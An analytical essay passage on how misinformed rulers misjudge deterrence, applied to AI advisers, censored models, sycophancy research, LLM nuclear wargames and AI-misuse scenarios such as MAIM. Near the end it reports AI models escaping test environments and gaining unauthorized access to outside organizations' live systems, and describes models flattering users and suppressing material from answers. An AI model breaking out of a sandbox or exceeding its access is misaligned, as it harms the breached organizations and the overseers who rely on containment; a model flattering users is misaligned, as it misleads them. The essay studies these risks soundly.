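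The administration argued that waiting would have been worse. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Israel was going to attack anyway, that Iran would have retaliated against American forces, and that striking first reduced American casualties. Officials also said that they had planned for Iran's likely responses. On this account, Trump heard the warnings and accepted the risks rather than ignoring them. Joe Kent, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, rejected the case for war and resigned in March, saying that Iran had posed no imminent threat.

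Mastro had written in 2025 that Trump seemed to be weakening the bureaucracy in the way Jost describes, and that leaders who do this may miscalculate because information doesn't reach them. If the press reports are accurate, this information did reach him. In that case, he seems to have received the advice and not followed it, and better channels would have changed little.

### What happens to people who object

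American officials faced much milder consequences for dissent than people in personalist regimes did. Wolfowitz publicly contradicted General Shinseki, but Shinseki finished his term, and Kent could explain his resignation to reporters. Stalin's intelligence chief, Proskurov, was shot. This difference probably affects what officials are willing to write down, and in 2003 American officials put specific warnings in writing before the war began.

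Democratic institutions did less to make presidents act on those warnings. Congress authorized force against Iraq in October 2002, before the January assessments existed, and didn't vote on the Iran war before the fighting started. A president who has made up his mind can overrule his experts much as Stalin overruled Fitin. These cases are consistent with Weeks's finding that democracies are no more peaceful than dictatorships in which civilian officials can remove the leader.

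Neither Iraq nor Iran could destroy the United States, so the two American cases are better compared with Putin's misjudgement of Ukraine than with his caution towards NATO. Leaders of every kind may forecast less carefully when a mistake won't destroy them, and they can also take longer to admit one. Bush replaced his defence secretary and changed strategy in Iraq only after his party lost control of Congress in November 2006, more than three and a half years into the war. Khrushchev, who faced an opponent with thousands of nuclear weapons, reversed himself in less than six days.

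## Studies of AI systems as advisers to leaders

A ruler who distrusts his officials can now ask a language model instead, a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, report that American companies began offering their models to US defence and intelligence agencies in late 2024. They expect such systems to inform decisions about going to war soon. Whether such a model would help a dictator depends on what it has learned from and who controls it.

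### How AI could deepen a ruler's delusions

In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI would favour dictatorships because it could exploit all the information they gather in one place. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues nearly the opposite. Every government needs to find out whether its policies are working. Democracies learn this from voters, journalists and opponents, but autocracies punish people who complain. AI seems to offer autocrats a way to learn what people want without letting them vote or protest, but it learns from figures that officials have falsified to protect their careers and from posts by citizens who are careful about what they write. The ruler's ideology also affects what his engineers build the system to look for. As a result, the paper argues, the system's output tends to confirm what the ruler already thinks while appearing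 scientific.

Such errors can reinforce themselves. If a program learns to spot dissidents from arrest records, the police will arrest more people from groups they already distrusted, and those arrests will enter the data as further evidence against the same groups. In a democracy, the people affected can protest or sue, sometimes successfully.

Better technology also doesn't remove the need for officials to enter the data. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an internet-based system for reporting diseases. When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, the local authorities didn't use the system, and until some important political meetings were over, they kept saying there were no new cases. This example doesn't involve AI, however, and the essay offered little direct evidence about AI in dictatorships. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked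 up to be* (Farrell, 2023) later described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims".

### What censorship does to AI systems

The political scientist Eddie Yang has since tested a similar argument. As Farrell describes it, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and scored them with a Chinese company's program for detecting politically sensitive content. Training on more censored posts barely improved accuracy, but adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly. Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that accuracy falls as repression increases, especially during political crises. Foreign posts are an imperfect substitute, since Chinese speakers abroad don't discuss politics the way people in China would if they could speak freely.

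Yang measured how well AI censors, which is a different task from advising a leader. Self-censorship should also distort the data less for questions of deterrence, because a ruler deciding whether to attack needs to know what a foreign government would do, and foreigners don't censor themselves for fear of him.

But propaganda also gets into models built abroad. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found 3.1 million Chinese documents matching state-coordinated media in one widely available training dataset. They then trained Llama 2, an American model, further on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese-language questions about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. In a separate test of commercial models, human raters found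 the Chinese answer more favourable than the English one in 75 percent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models answering in the local language favoured the government more where the press was less free. A ruler who consults a foreign model in his own language may therefore get some of his own propaganda back.

Models built under censorship have more obvious gaps. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36 percent of the time and another Chinese model, BaiChuan, 60 percent. No model from outside China refused more than 3 percent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. The difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models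 shrank on less sensitive questions, which suggests that censorship explains much of it, although Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove this.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek's R1 model about 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. They compared its answers with the reasoning it writes out before answering. On 72 topics, the reasoning contained keywords from the question but the answer contained none. Counting keywords is a crude measure, because an answer can discuss a subject in other words. Still, on some topics the model produced relevant material and then left it out of its answer, as a cautious aide might. A ruler could read the model's reasoning if someone gave him access to it, which he can't do with an aide's thoughts.

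### An adviser with no career to protect

Unlike Stalin's intelligence chief Proskurov, an AI model has no life, job or family to lose, so threats can't silence it. A model also lets a ruler avoid the trade-off between loyalty and competence, since nobody can win over a model with the promise of a post in the next government. In *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, Feldstein argues that AI helps autocrats with "principal-agent loyalty problems", the difficulty of getting subordinates to act in the ruler's interest. He is writing about repression, but the point also applies to advice.

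Such an adviser could correct many honest mistakes. Any current model could have told Saddam's colleagues in October 1990 that President Bush was not on the ballot that November. Models can also do more than look up facts. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) reports on models questioned at successive points in an ongoing war. The models often reasoned from military commitments, deterrence and material limits rather than political rhetoric, and some anticipated escalation before the fighting began.

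A ruler also does not have to use the model his own censors approved. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models and found that refusals and omissions mostly suited each developer's home audience. A foreign model may therefore give him franker answers about his country. Censorship also varies between models. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), ten of nineteen models treated factual claims critical of China much like any other political topic.

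The case for AI advisers is weaker when officials control the model. In China, companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a chatbot to the public, and according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, the rules in practice require them to keep politically sensitive data out of training. A ruler could order an unrestricted version, but someone would still have to install it, choose its source documents and perhaps type the questions. If the FSB department that misjudged Ukraine had loaded its own reports into a model in 2022, Putin would have received a well-written summary that repeated the department's mistakes.

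He might also have trusted it more than he trusted the department. Even a ruler who discounts his generals' promises may see no reason to discount a model's output. Suppose a ruler thinks there is an even chance that an attack would be safe, and believes that his model rates 80 percent of safe attacks and 20 percent of dangerous ones as safe. If it rates this attack as safe, his confidence should rise to 80 percent. But if his intelligence chief has fed the model slanted reports, so that it rates 70 percent of dangerous attacks as safe, the same rating justifies only 53 percent confidence.

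Erskine and Miller warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that this bias is worst when a technology is new and people overrate it, and that it may fade as they gain experience. A ruler would quickly gain experience with an AI system's advice on harvests and budgets, but not with its advice on nuclear retaliation.

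An adviser that isn't afraid also can't help a ruler who won't accept its answers. Saddam ordered his officers to correct their study of the 1991 war, and he could have ordered engineers to correct an AI model in the same way.

### Whether flattering answers change people's minds

An AI model may flatter its user even if nobody has tampered with it. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy. It arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. This resembles the yes-man problem, with the user as the boss.

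*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports the experiments most relevant to a leader in a dispute. The 11 models it tested endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human advisers did. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a personal conflict and read either a flattering or a more critical AI response. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight rounds. In both experiments, people who received flattery became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Flattering answers also received higher ratings. The experiments measured what people said they would do, so it isn't clear how many would have behaved differently.

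*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) looks at how flattery can mislead people without false statements. Its 557 participants tried to find a hidden rule behind sets of numbers while a chatbot gave them more examples. Some saw examples chosen to fit their current guess, and others used an unmodified GPT model. Both groups became more confident but seldom found the rule. Participants who saw examples drawn without regard to their guess found it about five times as often.

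Examples that a chatbot picks because they fit a guess are not evidence for that guess, even when they are all true. The same applies to the warning signs that KGB officers collected for Moscow. A ruler who asks a model for evidence that his enemy is weak could therefore be misled by accurate facts.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found a weaker effect. Participants discussed everyday tasks with an AI that was objective, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic or left at its default. After an average of 3.4 exchanges, their confidence had risen by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the four versions. Confidence fell in 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective version and 3.6 percent with the default, but the overall difference across the four versions narrowly missed statistical significance. Users also rated the objective version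 lower for respect than the strongly sycophantic one (3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47).

Flattery changed people's confidence and intentions when they already had a side to defend or a guess to test, but a few flattering exchanges about ordinary matters made little difference. A dictator planning a war is closer to the first situation. His dislike of blunt answers would also matter more than an ordinary user's, because his staff would notice it and could switch to a politer model.

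### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The first well-known simulations date from 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which five models ran imaginary countries, and all were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons. The 2025 paper repeated that kind of wargame with two simple changes to how people used the models, and escalation fell substantially. Developers have long since replaced the models used in the 2024 study.

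In the largest recent test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked eight models for advice on 151 expert-written scenarios, half of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

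No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were much more common, and threats and use together made up from 8 percent of answers for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. The country being advised affected the answers more than the wording did. Models chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Sentences stressing a threat to the state's survival and raising the option of a nuclear strike added at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues don't call the difference between countries a bias, because the models may be following each state's real doctrine.

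The answers were also inconsistent, with all five attempts producing the same one on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. An aide who asked such a question five times could pick the recommendation he expected the ruler to like and show it to him unaltered.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders themselves in 21 games between nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions. Payne scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for full nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions in words. The percentages below are the shares of games in which each model reached a given level.

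| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached full nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In Payne's simulation, GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose full nuclear war. However, the simulation included random accidents that made an action more extreme than the player intended, and these turned two of GPT-5.2's severe choices into full nuclear war. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing.

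Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's play a great deal. The median of its highest scores was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. The two sets of games used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

These results depend heavily on the set-up. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the study by Jensen and colleagues. Sonnet 4 was playing a leader through a long contest, while Sonnet 4.5 was answering a single question, so it is unclear whether the task or the model version explains the difference. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies.

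Payne's games also contain a mistake like Khamenei's. GPT-5.2 had made threats but mostly held back for 18 turns. On the last turn before the deadline, Gemini cited this record and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. Gemini misjudged its opponent by relying on past behaviour, even though it had no frightened subordinates to mislead it.

### The missing experiment

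None of these studies involved a dictator or his staff. The sycophancy experiments used ordinary people with little at stake, and in the simulations by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues, models played or advised imaginary versions of states. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared six models with human players in geopolitical simulations, but the humans were students. In each study, researchers who had no reason to fear the answers chose the model and wrote the questions.

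In a closer test, participants playing officials would use a model to prepare briefings for a leader, knowing that he could fine them for unwelcome news. The leader would then decide whether to attack an opponent who had threatened to retaliate. In some rounds he could also question a separate model that the officials couldn't alter. If his forecasts of retaliation improved only in those rounds, control of the model would matter more than its honesty. If he ignored the second model whenever its answers contradicted his views, the main problem would be his own beliefs.

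## How far the evidence carries over to AI misuse

No ruler is publicly known to have caused a catastrophe with AI, so forecasts have to rely on older cases of invasions, missiles and poison gas. How well those cases fit depends on how the catastrophe would happen. A ruler could order a biological attack or a cyberattack that his experts had prepared with AI. One of his security services could mount such an attack without telling him. His officials could hide a dangerous AI system's faults from him until he had put it into use. Or he could attack a rival state because he feared what its AI would soon be able to do.

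The table uses the values from the earlier example, in which the ruler gains 10 by going ahead and loses 100 if he is ruined. He therefore goes ahead whenever he thinks this adds less than 10 percentage points to his risk of ruin. The true values are invented.

| What happens | Belief that decides it | True value | He goes ahead if he believes | Closest case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He orders an attack | Chance that the victim traces it and ends his rule | 40% | Under 10% | Khrushchev's missiles in Cuba, 1962 |
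| A security service acts alone | None of the ruler's own | – | No error needed | Soviet officers who shot down a U-2 over Cuba, 1962 |
| He deploys an unsafe system | Chance that it causes a disaster that ruins him | 24% | Under 10% | Officials in Wuhan, January 2020 |
| He strikes out of fear | Chance of ruin if he waits (30% if he strikes) | 5% | Over 20% | The KGB's Operation RYAN, 1981–83 |

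### An attack the ruler orders

A victim can usually see where a nuclear missile came from, but the source of an epidemic or a computer intrusion is harder to establish. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that AI may make attacks even harder to trace, which would tempt anyone who thought they could escape blame. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that an AI system could imitate another country's coding style, so the victim might blame somebody else.

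Suppose the ruler will attack only if he thinks doing so adds less than 10 percentage points to his risk of losing power. The victim has an 80 percent chance of tracing the attack, and the ruler has a 50 percent chance of losing power if it does, so the attack actually adds 40 points. If he misjudges only one of these chances, he has to put the chance of being traced below 20 percent, or the chance of then losing power below 12.5 percent, before he will attack. Smaller errors are enough if he misjudges both, because the two chances multiply. If he estimates a 40 percent chance of being traced and a 20 percent chance of then losing power, he sees an added risk of 8 points and attacks.

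The hope of escaping blame also weakens a reassuring point from the earlier example, that a ruler has to be more deluded to do something more catastrophic. If ruin would be ten times worse for him, he goes ahead only if he thinks the added risk is below 1 percent, which here means he must think the chance of being traced is below 2 percent. He could more easily believe that about a disease that might look natural than about a missile launch, where the belief would be absurd.

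Khrushchev's deployment of missiles to Cuba is the closest case because it also depended on secrecy. The general who assured him that palm trees would hide the missiles knew little about missiles. A ruler planning an AI-assisted attack would have to ask a few hackers or biologists whether anyone could trace it, and they might want their project approved. Even honest experts would be guessing, because the answer depends on capabilities that foreign intelligence agencies keep secret. Iraq's restraint with its chemical and biological warheads in 1991 is encouraging, but Saddam could not have hoped to deny firing them.

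A ruler may also expect the victim to trace the attack but not to respond with force. Any use of a nuclear weapon crosses an obvious line, whereas cyberattacks range from stealing emails to cutting off a country's water. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American policy document raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, but "sufficiently damaging" is open to interpretation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think this vagueness can be useful. They point out that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, and that no rival seems interested in finding out which attacks would provoke retaliation. This is weak evidence, since few governments have had much to gain from a blackout in the United States.

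Vague red lines are more dangerous when a ruler can approach them gradually. Stalin began his blockade of Berlin with minor harassment of trains and watched how the Americans reacted. If a ruler tries a series of cyberattacks, each one that goes unanswered may convince him that a slightly worse one is safe.

The weapons are also untested. Nuclear powers exploded their bombs in tests, and everybody knew what had happened to Hiroshima. But a ruler can't test an epidemic without starting one, and a cyberattack that works on a copy of a power station may fail on the real one. His experts can exaggerate the effects with little risk that he will find out before he attacks, which leads him to expect too large a gain. Nobody seems to have challenged Saddam when he exaggerated what his new chemicals could do.

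A contagious disease may spread back to the attacker's own country, whether or not anyone blames him for the attack. Suppose a ruler is certain that nobody will trace the attack to him, but thinks there is a 15 percent chance that the disease will come back and bring down his government. The expected loss is 15, so he refrains. If his biologists assure him that their vaccine will protect the population, he may lower his estimate to 2 percent and attack.

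Aides may find it easier to warn a ruler about such a danger than about foreign retaliation. Ali Hassan al-Majid told Saddam that chemicals in Kuwait's sewers might drift out to sea and harm Iraqis, a warning that implied no criticism of Saddam or his army. But to give a similar warning, the biologists who made the vaccine would have to admit that their own work might fail.

### An operation the ruler did not order

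Khrushchev already understood how dangerous the Cuban missile crisis was, but that did not stop Soviet officers in Cuba from shooting down an American U-2 without asking Moscow. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, calls it a central danger for AI deterrence that there is always someone "who doesn't get the word". AI could make this worse by letting a small team do what used to require a large programme, which a ruler would have been more likely to notice.

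In April 2023 Rear Admiral Mike Studeman, who commanded the US Office of Naval Intelligence, told a conference that Xi Jinping was "not aware of everything his security forces are doing". Studeman said there were strong indications of this, but Elisabeth Braw's CEPA article about the remark doesn't say what they were. Studeman was also an intelligence officer making a claim that reflected badly on a rival's system.

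Braw suggests that Xi may not have known when a Chinese coast guard ship aimed a laser at a Philippine crew that February, temporarily blinding several of them. She concludes that he must have known about a plan to inspect merchant ships in the Taiwan Strait, because the operation was so prominent. She thinks he probably knows about the broad policy of harassing neighbours' fishing boats but not the details. If that is right, Chinese officers sometimes choose their own methods within a policy that Xi supports, which is far less drastic than releasing a pathogen without his approval.

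China's institutions also differ from those of Saddam's Iraq. The Communist Party has its own officials and committees throughout the armed forces, which makes it harder for a service to hide a large programme from the leadership. But it also means bad news has to pass through more layers. Studeman attributed Xi's ignorance partly to an unwieldy system of government, and said bad news sometimes gets altered on its way to the top.

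Foreign threats can still have an indirect effect. An officer considering acting alone weighs his own gain against his own risk, so a threat deters him only if he fears being punished himself. When Baker warned Aziz in 1991, he threatened everyone responsible as well as the regime. A government could also announce that it will hold a ruler to account for whatever his services do, which would give him a reason to supervise them. But the government might then have to choose between backing down and destroying a regime over something the ruler would have forbidden.

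Limiting how many units have access to the technology may do more. If 20 units have AI systems capable of a catastrophic attack, and each has a 1 percent chance of misusing them in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 18 percent. With five units it is about 5 percent.

### A dangerous system whose faults stay hidden

A ruler deciding whether to deploy an AI system, like one deciding whether to attack, weighs what he hopes to gain against the chance that it will cause a disaster big enough to ruin him. He can't estimate that chance himself, so he has to rely on technical staff, who may have promised him that the system would work.

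Suppose the engineers think there is a 24 percent chance of such a disaster. The head of their laboratory, who wants to seem in control, halves the figure and tells the minister 12 percent. The minister halves it again and tells the ruler 6 percent. The ruler would have waited if he had heard 12 percent, because the expected loss would still have exceeded the gain of 10. Having heard 6 percent, he goes ahead, even though neither official told a very large lie.

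The closest match to AI misuse is the case of the Wuhan officials who kept reporting no new coronavirus cases. They weren't trying to harm anybody, and threats from abroad would have been useless because nobody was planning an attack.

Rulers might also deploy AI to warn them of a nuclear attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that countries will take more risks with such systems if they doubt that their own nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. Engineers would have to train the system on simulated attacks, since real ones are rare, and would find it hard to know how well it worked. In 1983 a Soviet warning system, which did not use AI, wrongly showed American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction. An officer who trusted an AI system more than his own judgement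 might report a false alarm as a real attack.

Several incidents in 2026 showed that AI systems can cause harm nobody ordered. In July, OpenAI revealed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Moyo, 2026, *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*). Anthropic, which makes Claude, then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity tests. In three of them, Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to the live systems of three organizations.

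Anthropic's exercise required the models to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. Researchers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigate the incidents independently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a Claude model also took a series of unauthorized actions online in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. The usual safeguards against hacking were off in all these tests of Claude.

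No threat of retaliation would have prevented these break-ins, because nobody had decided to attack the organizations. None was a catastrophe, but a more capable model that made the same mistake in a hospital network or a power grid could do serious damage. Three incidents in 141,006 tests is about 21 per million, though the rate depends heavily on how carefully people set up the tests.

The delay before anyone noticed is also worrying. Moyo reports that the incidents dated back to April, and Anthropic found them only when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. Anthropic then published what it had found, but engineers in a personalist regime might keep such a discovery from their ruler. If the victim of a break-in traced it to a government laboratory, it might mistake an accident for an attack. The ruler would truthfully deny ordering it, but his denial would sound the same as a false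 one.

A ruler may also accept a danger that his engineers have described honestly. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton said the risk of igniting the atmosphere must be no more than three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10 percent chance of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. Honest engineers could not stop a ruler who reasoned this way. Someone would have to persuade him that falling behind was less dangerous than he thought.

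### Fear of a rival's AI

A ruler might also attack a rival to stop it from developing AI that would let it dominate or disarm him. With the figures in the table, he would attack only if he overestimated the danger of waiting by more than 15 percentage points. That danger is easier to misjudge than the danger of a missile force, because nobody knows how much power a given lead in AI would bring.

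The KGB's search for signs of a nuclear attack is the closest match. Its officers counted lighted windows and parked cars because they couldn't see American intentions. Agencies watching a rival's AI programme would count chips and data centres, which may reveal almost as little. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which American officials notice that China is stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Agencies could also miss a real advance. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than leading American ones, partly because of better algorithms.

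If each side thinks the other will attack once it notices its rival's progress, both have a reason to strike early. But Operation RYAN produced years of alarming reports without leading to an attack. A ruler who strikes a nuclear power's data centres still has to expect nuclear retaliation, and nothing about AI makes that danger hard to understand.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that states would fight a preventive war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as science fiction. An attack might also fail to eliminate the rival's programme, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Still, the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 rather than accept missiles in Cuba, and leaders might take a similar risk if they could see a rival's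 AI rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues also note that leaders who dismiss superintelligence may underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. The same ignorance could therefore make a ruler less likely to start a war but more likely to deploy an unsafe system.

Better information doesn't necessarily help. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash of RAND, an American research organization, studied which beliefs would make an attack more likely. The newsletter Import AI summed up their answer to whether the AI race makes war more likely as yes, "if people believe in powerful AI". If a rival really is about to gain overwhelming power, an honest adviser who says so makes the ruler think waiting is more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja think that Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might prefer outright war if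 it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' best models, a choice Putin could make even if he were well informed.

### The proposal to deter by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to use this fear. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization; Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Wang now leads Meta's AI work. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeded, because the rival could use the technology to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Knowing this, they say, states would hesitate to start such a project. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

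The proposal is a series of increasingly severe steps, starting with a state spying on its rival's AI developers. The state could then secretly steal a model or spoil its training, openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally bomb them. After that, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. To keep the conflict from escalating uncontrollably, governments would tell one another in advance what they would do, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

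The proposal is meant to stop states from racing for dominance, so it wouldn't directly deter a ruler from using an existing model to make a biological weapon. It also assumes that the people it deters are rational. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep AI chips away from "rogue actors", including small pariah states, partly because such actors are less predictable. So although they don't rely on deterrence for a ruler like Kim Jong Un, they do rely on it for China, where Xi has removed many of the checks on his own power.

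Critics think misperception would be a serious problem even between cautious governments. Wildeford and Delaney list features of nuclear deterrence that MAIM lacks. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, and nobody has agreed which step would justify an attack. Rivals may not be able to see a hidden project or judge how dangerous a visible one is. The United States might also think a Chinese threat was a bluff. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an earlier warning he made with two colleagues that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

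Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM, and that inspections and discussions would reduce them. They also think that a period in which AI systems did all the research to improve AI would last months or years, giving rivals time to react. They argue that exact thresholds aren't essential because governments can clarify their positions over time and, if all else fails, the early acts of sabotage will show that a project has crossed a line.

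Sabotage is a weak warning if the ruler is isolated. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are hard to predict even without interference, which makes secret sabotage easier to hide. The same unpredictability lets engineers blame a bad model on a technical fault, or report nothing and try again. The saboteurs may then think they have sent a warning that the ruler never receives. Open attacks on data centres would get his attention, but they are much closer to war.

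The threat may also be too mild. Political scientists at RAND objected that a ruler who gives up his programme loses about as much as one whose programme the enemy wrecks. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines what else the scheme would need to deter rulers. Suppose success is worth 100 to a ruler and the programme costs 10. If the only penalty is failure, he continues unless he thinks the chance of sabotage is above 90 percent. If sabotage also brings a further punishment worth 50, he stops if he thinks the chance is above 60 percent. Even then, a ruler whose security chief promises to protect the laboratory may carry on.

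Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would give either side total dominance. Leaders who agree have less reason to strike early. He acknowledges that leaders' beliefs will matter at least as much as the facts, and that a sudden breakthrough could change their minds. Both proposals would be safer if rulers had accurate information, but under Mazarr's, a mistaken ruler would at least have no standing sabotage plan to activate.

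### Getting a threat through to an isolated ruler

A private message from one government to another's ruler bypasses the aides who might soften it. Baker's warning to Aziz in 1991 reached Baghdad accurately, and Burns warned Putin directly in 2021. But Putin thought he could bear the economic penalties he was warned about and invaded Ukraine anyway, so accurate delivery is not enough on its own to deter a ruler.

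In a message meant to deter AI misuse, the sender would have to explain both the punishment and how it would know whom to punish. The ruler's own experts may have told him that nobody could trace the attack, and a general threat wouldn't correct this main error. The sender could show him evidence that it had traced earlier intrusions to particular units in his security services. This would reveal some of its methods, but a few such demonstrations might deter him more than a stronger threat would. If the weapon were a contagious disease, the sender could also give him its scientists' estimate of how the epidemic would spread back to his country. He would have reason to distrust an enemy's figures, but he could ask his own scientists to check them, or an AI adviser that his staff didn't control.

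A government can be specific about the punishment without setting a precise threshold. It can say that it will remove a ruler who causes mass deaths with a biological weapon, but leave out how many deaths it would tolerate so that it doesn't invite him to stop just short of that number. The punishment should also affect him personally, since rulers like Saddam have put up with enormous harm to their countries. Sending the same message to the commanders and scientists who would carry out the attack gives them a reason to object and makes it harder for any one aide to misrepresent it.

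The ruler also has to believe that he will be safe if he refrains. Suppose he puts his risk of ruin at 30 percent if he attacks and 25 percent if he doesn't. Attacking adds only 5 percentage points of risk, so he attacks. A new threat might raise the risk he sees in attacking to 40 percent, but if it also convinces him that his enemies mean to destroy him, the risk he sees in refraining could rise to 35 percent, and the difference would still be 5 points. If an assurance lowers the risk of refraining to 10 percent while the risk of attacking stays at 30, attacking adds 20 points and he refrains.

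Such assurances are hard to make credible after the American attacks on Venezuela and Iran. A public promise is more believable than a private one because breaking it does more harm to the government that made it. Mazarr wants any American pledge not to attack China's AI programme to become formal doctrine. A promise limited to one subject is also easier to keep than a general promise of friendship.

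McDermott thinks status and personal safety matter more to personalist rulers than money or territory, and that threats tend to make them commit further to their course because they believe only victory will keep them safe. She suggests showing them respect, even flattering them. Richard Nixon's visit to China in 1972, for example, opened the way to better relations. The basketball player Dennis Rodman, whose old team Kim Jong Un loved, began visiting North Korea in 2013 and helped get an American prisoner released. McDermott imagines a White House dinner for Kim might achieve more than years of negotiation, though she concedes it would cause an outcry at home and alarm allies like Japan.

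Respect can help in two ways. If a ruler wants a weapon or a crisis partly for the attention it brings, giving him some attention beforehand reduces what he would gain from acting. It also creates contacts that don't run through his frightened officials. But there is little evidence that it changes major decisions. Kim met Donald Trump three times in 2018 and 2019 and paused his long-range missile tests for several years, but he kept his nuclear weapons. Rewarding a ruler straight after a threat could also teach him to make more threats.

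McDermott also recommends offering rulers a safe place to go. Mengistu Haile Mariam of Ethiopia found refuge in Zimbabwe after losing power in 1991, and Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso went to the Ivory Coast in 2014 under a deal France brokered. These offers are meant to get rulers to leave office, which is compellence. For deterrence, an exit matters most when a ruler is about to fall anyway. He may then be tempted to use a catastrophic weapon as a last gamble, and a believable offer of exile gives him something to lose. McDermott thinks the International Criminal Court's indictment of Putin, however morally justified, may make such an exit harder.

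### Where threats need help from defences

Even a clearly communicated threat won't stop an officer who acts alone or a system that its builders don't understand. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend keeping dangerous tools out of the wrong hands. Governments would track advanced AI chips and prevent smuggling, developers would protect their models from theft, and safeguards in the models would block requests for help with weapons. These measures don't depend on what a ruler believes about retaliation. They are less useful against a government that already has chips and models or can steal them. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

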